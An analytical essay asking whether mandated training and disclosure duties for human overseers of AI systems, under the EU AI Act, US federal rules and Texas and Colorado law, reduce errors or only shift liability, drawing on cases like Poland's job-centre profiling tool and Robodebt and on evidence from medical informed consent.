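# Do mandatory training and disclosure duties for AI overseers improve outcomes, or only move liability?

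## What must happen for a duty on AI overseers to prevent harm?

An AI overseer is a person who checks an AI system's outputs and has formal authority to reject them. Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use overseers because AI systems make mistakes, and under many laws, including the EU AI Act, overseers are meant to catch those mistakes before they hurt anyone. To make the checking work, some of these laws also require the employer to train the overseer, the system's maker to tell the overseer about its limits, or someone to declare that a check took place. Critics argue that these duties leave most of the errors in place and mainly determine who is liable for them.

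A 2014 reform gave caseworkers in Polish job centres a profiling tool to oversee. The tool used 24 pieces of information about each unemployed person, such as age, disability and time out of work, to put the person into one of three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Around 30% were put in the third group, for people with the most serious difficulties, and local offices had little to offer them. Caseworkers could accept or refuse the tool's result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early figures showed that they refused just under 1 in 100. Staff mostly lacked the time to think a case through, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adds that caseworkers had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the tool, and that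 some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

A refusal rate of 1% proves little by itself, since it would be about right if the tool were wrong 1% of the time. Such a low error rate is hard to believe because Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, though that finding doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. The government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019.

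The Polish tool was a scoring formula, much simpler than current AI, but the caseworker's task was the same. That task is becoming more common. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that US states are giving AI some of the work of rechecking who qualifies for public health cover and food aid, programmes in which an eligible person can lose their benefits because of a slightly misreported income.

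### Who does what, and what goes wrong

The provider, which develops the AI system or puts it on the market, tends to know most about where the system fails. The deployer uses the system in its work, as the job centres did, and usually employs the overseer. It also decides the overseer's hours, targets and freedom to disagree.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom the organisation has prepared for the job and put in a position to intervene. By their definition, a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is not an overseer. Many of the Polish caseworkers would not qualify. But laws and employers assign the role before anyone knows whether the person can fill it, and people may never find out, so a wider definition that includes everyone given the role is more useful for judging what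 the duties achieve.

The best-known failure of overseers is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience.

Automation bias leads to over-reliance, or accepting an AI output that is wrong. The evidence suggests that under-reliance, or rejecting an output that is right, can also matter in practice. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers in a Colorado county deciding which of 207 reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Some teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20. They tended to discount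 scores that differed from their own view, and the researchers found only two instances of anyone changing a decision because of a high score. The transcripts do not show whether the caseworkers or the scores were right about the children, so they cannot establish whether this was under-reliance or good sense.

An overseer therefore needs error discrimination, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, rather than more or less trust in all of them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice at the right moments. A caseworker can trust a system highly, and happen to be right to do so, yet be unable to identify any of its errors.

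### The steps from duty to outcome

Suppose a job centre must warn its caseworkers that the score tends to be wrong for people with gaps in their work history. Six things must happen before the warning helps a claimant. The caseworker must receive it, understand it, including whether the score errs too high or too low, and remember it months later. She must then apply it on a busy afternoon when a claimant with such a gap turns up in a long queue. She must also override the score correctly, and with three groups to choose from, she can easily replace one wrong answer with another. Finally, the override must take effect.

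The warning works only if all six steps succeed, so their success rates multiply. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, given success in the steps before it, the warning would work in about 53% of the cases it was meant for. At 80%, it would work in about 26%. These rates are made up, and real ones will differ between steps, but if any one step almost always fails, the warning will too, however reliable the other steps are.

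Training and notices act mainly on the early steps. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. She needs causal power, meaning that her action can change the result, and epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it. She also needs enough self-control to choose an action and carry it through, which fatigue or boredom can take away, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. A course can improve her knowledge, and perhaps her intentions, but it cannot lift a manager's ban on overrides. The paper calls a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option" and gives a broken stop button as one example. The "refuse" button was close to a pseudo-option in the Polish offices that forbade overrides.

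Knowledge also does little to prevent harm without the right incentives. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to EDPS, they had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. More training would have targeted staff's understanding, which was already reasonably good.

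The effect of workload is unclear. Theory predicts that people under time pressure rely more on automation, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites experiments in which some participants did so and others relied on it less. The effort needed to correct the AI may have a more consistent effect than time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A deployer should expect the same if accepting a suggestion takes one click but overriding it requires filling in a form with a written justification.

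In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) draws a similar lesson from the Polish tool. Earlier research focused on the limits of human cognition, but she found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how caseworkers supervised the algorithm.

A deployer can usually show an inspector a record that every overseer completed the course or received the notice. That record measures only the first of the six steps. A quiz at the end of the course also measures the second. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes regulators as choosing between checklists, which are simple but potentially ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources.

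Asking staff for their opinion is also easy, but their answers can mislead. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI tool that drafts questions for people deciding unemployment claims in Colorado. Staff rated the tool highly, and results with it were better than historical results. But staff who used it worked no better or faster than colleagues in the same trial who didn't. The trial tested a tool rather than a training course, but staff can just as easily like a course that doesn't improve their work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a much harder standard to meet.

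### An example with invented numbers

Even a duty that changes what overseers do may fail to reduce errors. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about benefits and gets 50 wrong. If an overseer catches 20 of those errors but also overrides 19 of the 950 correct outputs, 49 decisions end up wrong instead of 50. The table compares her with two overseers who have had different kinds of training. All the numbers are invented.

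| Overseer | AI errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs overridden (of 950) | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Untrained | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Trained to be more suspicious | 25 | 57 | 82 |
| Trained to tell errors apart | 35 | 19 | 34 |

The second kind of training cuts wrong decisions by almost a third. The first kind makes outcomes considerably worse, but it would look like a success in an evaluation that counted only the errors caught, which rose from 20 to 25.

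This is because correct outputs outnumber errors 19 to 1. An overseer therefore does net good only if her rate of catching errors is more than 19 times her rate of overriding correct outputs. The untrained overseer catches 40% of errors and overrides 2% of correct outputs, a ratio of 20. In every 1,000 outputs, she catches 20 errors and overrides 19 correct outputs, for a net gain of one correct decision.

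Oddly, a better AI system raises the bar. If the system made only 10 errors in 1,000, an overseer with the same two rates would catch 4 of them and spoil about 20 correct outputs. About 26 people would get the wrong decision, against 10 with no overseer at all. (A real overseer might notice the improvement and override less often.)

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate the two things that training might change. One is sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors. The other is response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. Sensitivity has a standard measure, d′:

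d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs overridden)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity is 1.80 for the untrained overseer, 1.55 for the suspicious one and 2.58 for the discriminating one. The suspicious overseer is therefore slightly worse than the untrained one at telling errors from correct outputs. Even if her sensitivity had stayed at 1.80, with 57 wrong overrides she would catch about 30 errors and still make 77 wrong decisions.

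The table's result does depend on the assumption that all wrong decisions are equally bad. A family wrongly refused food aid may suffer far more than the state loses by wrongly paying one. If all the AI's errors are wrongful refusals and all the overseer's are wrongful payments, the suspicious overseer does less harm than the untrained one when a wrongful refusal is more than 7.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Some people would accept that ratio, but anyone who defends suspicion-raising training on these grounds should say that they count wrongful refusals as worse, and by how much.

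### Who pays is a separate question

The debate about these duties concerns both whether they reduce harm and whether they change who pays for it or takes the blame. Liability shifting is a change in who pays or takes the blame without a matching fall in harm.

A duty on overseers can reduce harm, move liability, do both or do neither. In the invented benefits office, 49 decisions are wrong and the agency compensates the victims. If a good course brings the number down to 34 and the agency still pays for those, harm falls and liability stays where it was. If the course teaches nothing, but each caseworker must now sign a statement that she has reviewed the score, and the signature makes her answerable for the result, 49 people are still harmed and liability moves from the agency to its staff. A good course and a signature together would reduce errors and make caseworkers answerable for the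 ones that remain. A slideshow that nobody acts on and no court takes into account changes neither harm nor liability.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, believes that many existing rules fit the pattern of the useless course with a signature. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require, and that the policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability onto frontline staff. The first claim rests on experiments and is strong, though Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people did find a system's errors. The second claim goes beyond what his survey can support. Policy texts can show how an agency could avoid blame, but finding out how often caseworkers are actually blamed requires court cases, disciplinary files and insurance payouts.

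When liability does fall on the overseer, that person may have had little control over the result. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but warn against treating this as a legal test. Overseers seem to judge themselves in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended in a drone crash, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. A court or an employer might judge them differently.

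The two questions are separate, but blame can affect harm by changing how overseers behave. The Polish caseworkers expected trouble if they overrode the computer, and they almost never did. Punishing them for missed errors instead would presumably have led to more overrides, but it would not have helped them identify which scores were wrong.

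## What do current laws require of overseers?

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on both providers and deployers. The provider must explain how well the system works and build it so that a person can control it. The deployer must choose competent overseers and tell people when it uses AI in decisions about them. But most of these duties do not apply yet, and the EU weakened its general training duty in July 2026. American rules are narrower and mostly concern government staff.

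### AI literacy

Article 4 concerns the AI literacy of staff at every provider and deployer, regardless of how much risk the AI system poses. The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It does not explicitly include checking outputs or recognizing wrong ones.

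From 2 February 2025, the original wording of the EU AI Act's literacy duty required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" (Data Protection Report, *AI literacy*, 2025). The Act did not define a sufficient level, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, only partly clarified it. The Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warned that telling staff to read a system's instructions might often be "ineffective and insufficient". In *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, the law firm CMS advised businesses to keep records of their training sessions but said they needed no formal certificate.

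The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

The old wording contained a soft goal. An inspector who questioned caseworkers and found that they did not understand the scores could have asked the job centre why its best efforts had left them at that level. Under the new wording, the job centre can reply that it offered a course, and the inspector would judge that course rather than what caseworkers had learned from it. The course must still take account of what staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect, so a general talk about chatbots might fall short for people who check benefit scores.

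In November 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, which would have taken the duty off companies. The Commission and the member states would have had to foster AI literacy instead, although deployers of high-risk systems would have kept a separate training duty. The European Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies. Its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a package of amendments under which AI providers would have to take steps to help improve their staff's literacy. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to a joint text in May 2026, and the Parliament adopted it on 16 June. On literacy, the joint text is closer to the Parliament's position than to the Commission's.

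In the preamble to the new regulation, the European Union says that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and made compliance more burdensome, particularly for small ones. The concern about burden is reasonable, but the EU cites no evidence there on whether the old duty had made anyone better at using AI.

There was little enforcement to learn from. In most cases, Article 4 is enforced by national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, they were due to start enforcing it on 3 August 2026. The stronger wording had been removed a week earlier.

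The penalty depends on who enforces the duty. The Act's main list of breaches with an EU-wide maximum fine omits Article 4, so each member state sets its own penalties, which can be fines, warnings or other measures. The Commission's AI Office can fine the companies it supervises, mainly those that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, for breaking any applicable provision, listed or not. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large AI developer that neglected its staff's AI literacy could in theory face a fine on that scale, while a hospital using the developer's chatbot would face the penalties set by its own country.

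### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act's more specific duties cover only "high-risk" AI. This category includes listed uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services, policing and border control, as well as AI in some products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Polish profiling tool would probably count as a listed use, since it determined what public help people could get.

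The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the provider to supply instructions that include the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it and any known circumstances that affect it. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people. A provider that knew its scores were unreliable for people with gaps in their work history would probably have to disclose this in the instructions.

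A caseworker can use an overall accuracy figure of 95% to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to find them. A warning that the system is less accurate for a particular group would help her decide which cases to check. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to inform the deployer, so the caseworker may never see the instructions herself. She depends on Articles 14 and 26 to get this information.

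Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable an overseer to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
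- stop the system safely

This list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. The ability to override and stop the system gives her causal power, and understanding and interpretation give her epistemic access. The list covers self-control less fully and does not address whether she wants to reduce the risk. Its item on automation bias covers only awareness, and an overseer can know that people tend to follow machines and still do so herself.

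The article also describes preventing or minimising risk as the aim of oversight, without specifying how many errors an overseer must catch.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. Only 9% would get past both if their mistakes were independent, but if the same faces fooled both, 30% would still get through, as many as with one checker. National or EU lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do a lot of damage, if they consider the check disproportionate.

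Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change this sentence. The training duty for high-risk systems is therefore still stronger than Article 4's. Article 26 would also have applied to the bans on overrides in some Polish job centres, since a caseworker under such a ban lacks the necessary authority.

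Article 26 is less clear about whether "support" includes enough time for each case, and it does not mention performance targets, which caused much of the harm in Robodebt. The Act does not settle whether an overseer has the support she needs if her employer rewards her only for speed. A regulator could argue that she does not. The employer could point to Article 26(3), which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures.

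Article 26(5) addresses harm more directly. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use of the system. But a deployer that never measures its errors will seldom have reason to think so.

None of these articles imposes a duty on an individual caseworker. Similarly, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that, under the Act's labelling rules, an employee who follows a company's instructions is not a separate deployer. So the Act itself does not move liability from the agency to its staff, although an employer might still discipline an overseer who missed an error, and other laws determine who compensates the victim.

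### Telling the people affected

Some of the Act's duties depend on people outside the deployer to notice mistakes. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a system on the high-risk list makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

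A claimant may well spot an error that the overseer missed, because she knows her own income and work history. But a notice that the agency uses AI need not state her score, which facts it was based on or whether anyone checked it. An explanation under Article 86 would be more helpful, but she has to ask for it. Green raises the same concern about laws that let people request a human review after an automated decision. Many people don't know about the right, or lack the means to use it, and the harm may have happened before a remedy arrives.

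### The delay

The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The new regulation postpones Articles 13, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had wanted the timetable to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final law uses the fixed dates the Parliament proposed.

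If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. This exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a bank could buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age. A job centre with a tool like Poland's could still have nearly four years from now before Article 26 required it to give its caseworkers any authority.

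Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. A claimant who asked for an explanation under it today would probably hear that no system yet counts as high-risk.

The delay also means nobody can yet measure how these duties affect error rates. For now, the evidence has to come from experiments and from similar, older duties in other fields.

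### Avoiding a label through human review

Article 50(4) took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026. It requires deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. Deployers don't have to label text that has gone through human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a weather service must label storm warnings that an AI system posts on its own, but not warnings that a forecaster has checked and the service takes editorial responsibility for.

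Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge, deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar, signing off quickly or having another AI system review the text doesn't count. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption lapses. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

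A publisher gets this exemption for reviewing the text and taking editorial responsibility for it. The review can reduce errors, and editorial responsibility determines who answers for those that remain. Readers lose the label but get more accurate text if the reviewer checks the text properly; otherwise they gain only someone to hold responsible for errors.

Readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled AI-written article was reviewed, and regulators may also struggle to. The guidelines allow a publisher to identify who is responsible in its website's terms and conditions, but to prove that someone checked the facts, it needs a record of what the reviewer checked. Publishers who think that readers avoid AI-written text will be the most tempted to skip the review and drop the label anyway.

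### Rules in the United States

Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules concern "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people who operate such a system have enough training to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. They must also test the system before use, monitor it afterwards, allow for human intervention and offer affected people a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

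Like Article 26(2), the memorandum's training duty specifies what the training is for. It may have more practical effect because it comes with testing and monitoring, which could reveal that trained operators still miss errors. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, and the administration that issued it decides how strictly to apply it.

Texas has taken a simpler approach. A 2025 law, House Bill 3512, requires state and local government employees to complete a state-certified AI course every year if they use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. An auditor can check compliance from a list of names. The requirement applies whether or not the employee oversees any AI, so someone who answers emails all day and someone who reviews AI-assisted refusals of benefits must both take a course, though the second job is far more demanding.

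Colorado's law is the least settled. Its 2024 AI Act required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. It set no training standard for the reviewers. In 2025 legislators postponed the start date from February to June 2026 so they could reconsider the law, so the 2024 text may not reflect what Colorado employers must do now.

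### Green's three types of policy

These laws fit a pattern that Green found in 2022 when he sorted his 41 documents by what they emphasised most. Twenty, like the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 stressed that a person must keep discretion over the final decision. The remaining seven, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, called for "meaningful" human involvement.

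Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid. Read literally, they stop applying once any person takes part, so an agency has a reason to add someone who approves everything. Later guidance on the GDPR tries to rule this out. Policies on discretion give the person real power, but Green cites evidence that people often use it badly. Judges in several parts of the US overrode recommendations to release defendants so often that detention rates rose. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as they were. He also mentions one evaluation, however, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

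The policies on meaningful involvement all said that the overseer should understand how the system works, consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm, and have the competence and authority to disagree. Green objected that none of them provided a standard for deciding whether a particular arrangement was meaningful. The final AI Act is more detailed but leaves the same gap, since it lists what an overseer needs without specifying how well she must perform.

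His counts are a rough guide to what legislators prefer. He found the documents through searches, news stories and academic papers, and only 23 of them were proposed or enacted laws. Ten concerned controversial American tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare. All ten stressed discretion, and without them the number of documents that did so would fall from 14 to four.

### Inputs, capabilities and results

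The duties also differ in what an organisation must show to comply. An input duty requires it to show that it supplied something, such as a course, a document or a notice. A capability duty requires it to show that the overseer can do something, whether or not she does it on a given day. A result duty would require it to show that fewer people suffered wrong decisions.

None of the duties in the table requires a particular result, such as catching a set share of errors. There are some good reasons for this. Agencies often learn that a decision was wrong only months later, if at all, and a required catch rate could encourage overseers to reject outputs indiscriminately. Inputs such as training are also much easier to inspect. But the two EU duties that most clearly require overseers to be capable, Articles 14(4) and 26(2), are among those that do not yet apply.

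| Duty | What the organisation must do | What it demands | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support the AI literacy of staff | Input | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Give the deployer instructions, including accuracy and known limits | Input | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Design the system so that an overseer can understand, override and stop it | Capability | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
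| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Have two qualified people confirm a biometric match | Input (two checks) and capability | From December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Choose overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Capability, with training as an input | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 26(7) and 26(11) | Tell workers and other affected people about the AI | Input | From December 2027 or August 2028 (listed uses only for 26(11)) |
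| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain a decision to an affected person who asks | Input | On paper since August 2026, in practice probably from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Label certain AI text, or review it and take editorial responsibility | Input, with a minimum standard for the review | Since August 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Train operators of high-impact AI to interpret and act on its output | Capability, with training as an input | Issued April 2025, with a year to comply |
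| Texas House Bill 3512 | Have staff complete a certified course every year | Input | Since September 2025 |

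## What do consent forms and other mandated disclosures show?

The instructions required by Article 13 of the AI Act are a form of mandated disclosure, where the law makes the better-informed party give standard information to the other. Lawmakers have used mandated disclosure for decades in medicine, lending and consumer protection, so there is far more evidence about patients and borrowers than about AI overseers.

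In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010, final version 2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider drew on other researchers' studies to conclude that mandated disclosure generally doesn't inform people or improve their decisions. They also searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure requirements, on subjects ranging from home loans to dog breeding. In a 2014 book, they urged lawmakers to abandon mandated disclosure.

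### Why lawmakers like disclosure and recipients ignore it

According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, lawmakers turn to disclosure when a scandal puts pressure on them to act. It lets them respond at almost no cost to the government, without controlling prices or banning products. Companies seldom fight it, because the alternative may be stricter. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders state their interest rates and fees. If borrowers still choose badly, lawmakers tend to conclude that the disclosure needs more detail, so they expand the requirements.

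Vague requirements lead disclosers to include too much. American doctors, for example, must describe the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. Ben-Shahar and Schneider list more than 20 possible side effects of aspirin, from heartburn to a life-threatening allergic reaction, and ask which ones a doctor should mention. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to mention them all. An AI provider could likewise respond to Article 13 by listing every weakness it can think of. A caseworker would then have to find the warning about gaps in work history among dozens of others.

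Most people don't read the disclosures they receive. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, about 1 person in 1,000 scrolled through a website's terms before agreeing to them. The median visit lasted 29 seconds, enough to read less than a tenth of a typical page. Another website offered $1,000 in its software licence, and nobody claimed the money for four months, after 3,000 downloads.

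Improving one form does little to reduce the number of forms people receive. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) describes a mortgage form that the US consumer finance regulator redesigned. It did well in tests, but it is one of at least 50 forms that borrowers get when they complete a loan. He compares attention to an overgrazed common, because each new disclosure uses up a little more of it and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total.

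This argument resembles the six-step chain from warning to outcome, since lawmakers, disclosers and recipients must all do their part before a disclosure helps anyone. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider were arguing for a position, and some of their evidence is anecdotal. Examples of failure don't establish how often disclosure fails. They concede that nutrition labels seem relatively successful, though they doubt how much of the change in people's shopping the labels caused.

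### What patients and trial participants understand

The evidence on medical consent is stronger, because researchers have spent decades testing what people understand. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of patients in clinical trials or their parents and guardians. About 76% understood that they could leave the trial at any time. 67% understood the risks and side effects, but only 55% could name at least one risk. Only 52% understood that their treatment would be chosen at random.

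At most 52% of participants, then, could have understood all three points. If understanding one point had no connection with understanding another, the share would be about 26%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since people who grasp one point are more likely to grasp the rest. (The three percentages also come from partly different sets of studies, so this is only a rough guide.)

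Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years. In some of the studies, researchers questioned people months or years after they had signed, so part of the apparent lack of understanding may be forgetting. That distinction matters little for an overseer, because a warning she has forgotten is no more useful than one she never understood. In a later review, *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) also found that patients' understanding was limited.

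Disclosure can affect what people decide, though the effect may be small or short-lived. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research in which patients rarely changed their minds after a doctor had informed them. They also describe American laws that required doctors to tell breast cancer patients about alternatives to removing the whole breast. Use of the less drastic operation rose by 6 to 13%, but the increase lasted only 3 to 12 months. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review in which people with more information and more time to think tended to be less willing to join a trial.

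### Better forms or longer conversations

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to help people understand what they were agreeing to. In real studies, rewriting the consent form raised test scores by an average of 0.57 standard deviations, a gain that could be due to chance. The gain was 2.23 in simulations, in which people read about a study that they were not going to join. Most trials of rewritten forms were simulations, so the overall average was 1.73, which makes rewriting the form look like the most effective approach. For longer discussions, the paper reports an average gain of 0.53 in its summary but 1.03 in its results, both statistically significant.

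The individual results from real studies are more informative. The table covers the trials in which people deciding whether to join a real study got a simplified consent form or a discussion that was longer or more thorough.

| Change | Participants | Usual score (%) | Score with the change (%) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form | Cancer patients and healthy volunteers | 69 | 70 | No |
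| Simplified form | Cancer patients | 69 | 72 | No |
| Simplified form | Elderly volunteers | 68 | 70 | No |
| Simplified form | Heart patients | 71 | 74 | No |
| Group discussion instead of individual counselling | Parents in India | 73 | 73 | No |
| Extra phone call from a nurse | Cancer patients | 66 | 83 | Yes |
| Extra conversation with a doctor | HIV patients | 60 | 63 | No |
| Doctors follow a procedure for full disclosure | Cancer patients | 62 | 74 | Yes |

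The simplified forms added about 2 percentage points on average, and the discussions about 8. Four trials of each are too few to be sure that discussions work better, and two of the four discussions had little or no effect. Still, a deployer that spends its whole budget on rewriting the instructions is probably making a mistake.

Testing people may help too. In one trial, elderly volunteers who got any question wrong took the quiz again, up to three times. They ended with a score of 89%, compared with 69% for the others, but some of them may have just learned the answers to that quiz.

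Nishimura and colleagues found that improved consent forms and multimedia tended to help people retain information, but found no overall improvement in retention from longer discussions. An overseer may therefore need both a conversation at the start and something short to look at later.

Even intensive efforts to inform people can fall short. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a study in which researchers tried to teach patients how their health plans' payments could influence their doctors. The researchers mailed them the information, then phoned to quiz them and repeat the main points. The patients' knowledge rose considerably, but most still answered no more than half the questions correctly.

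### The signed form as evidence

A consent form can also protect the doctor legally, even if the patient never read it. If she sues, claiming that nobody told her about a risk, the doctor can produce a signed form that names it. She can argue that she didn't understand the form, or that a nurse handed it to her on the way to the operating theatre, but she must then explain why her signature doesn't show that she was told. The form is less useful against a claim that the doctor was careless, because accepting the known risks of an operation does not mean accepting negligence.

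Ben-Shahar and Schneider discuss the case of Rena Truman, who died of cervical cancer. Her doctor had repeatedly urged her to have a smear test but had not told her what could happen if she didn't. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that a doctor's duty to inform can include the risks of refusing a test. If Truman had signed a refusal form listing those risks, it would have helped the doctor in court whether or not she had read it.

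Informing patients and protecting the hospital from lawsuits call for different forms. Patients learn most from a short text about their own operation, given well in advance, with someone to answer questions. A long list of risks is safer for a defence lawyer, and it matters little when the patient signs it, as long as it is before the operation. One unit of the University of Michigan's hospital used a single statement for all its varied procedures and gave it to patients just before theirs began. The hospital got its signatures, but the statement could hardly teach patients much about their own treatment.

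It is unclear how much liability these forms shift. According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, patients rarely sue over consent except as an addition to a malpractice claim, few win, and the damages are modest. The forms may deter such lawsuits, or the lawsuits may never have been much of a threat. A signature is so easy to collect that a hospital has reason to get one even if it offers only slight protection.

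Similarly, if an employer has overseers sign a statement that they have read about an AI system's limits, the statement is evidence that the employer passed on the information. It is weak evidence that the overseers understood it, since about a third of the people in Tam and colleagues' studies did not understand the risks of trials that they or their children were asked to join.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

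Disclosure can also do harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisers who gain if their clients make a particular choice. Disclosing this interest could lead the advisers to exaggerate more, and even when clients knew of it, they discounted the advice too little.

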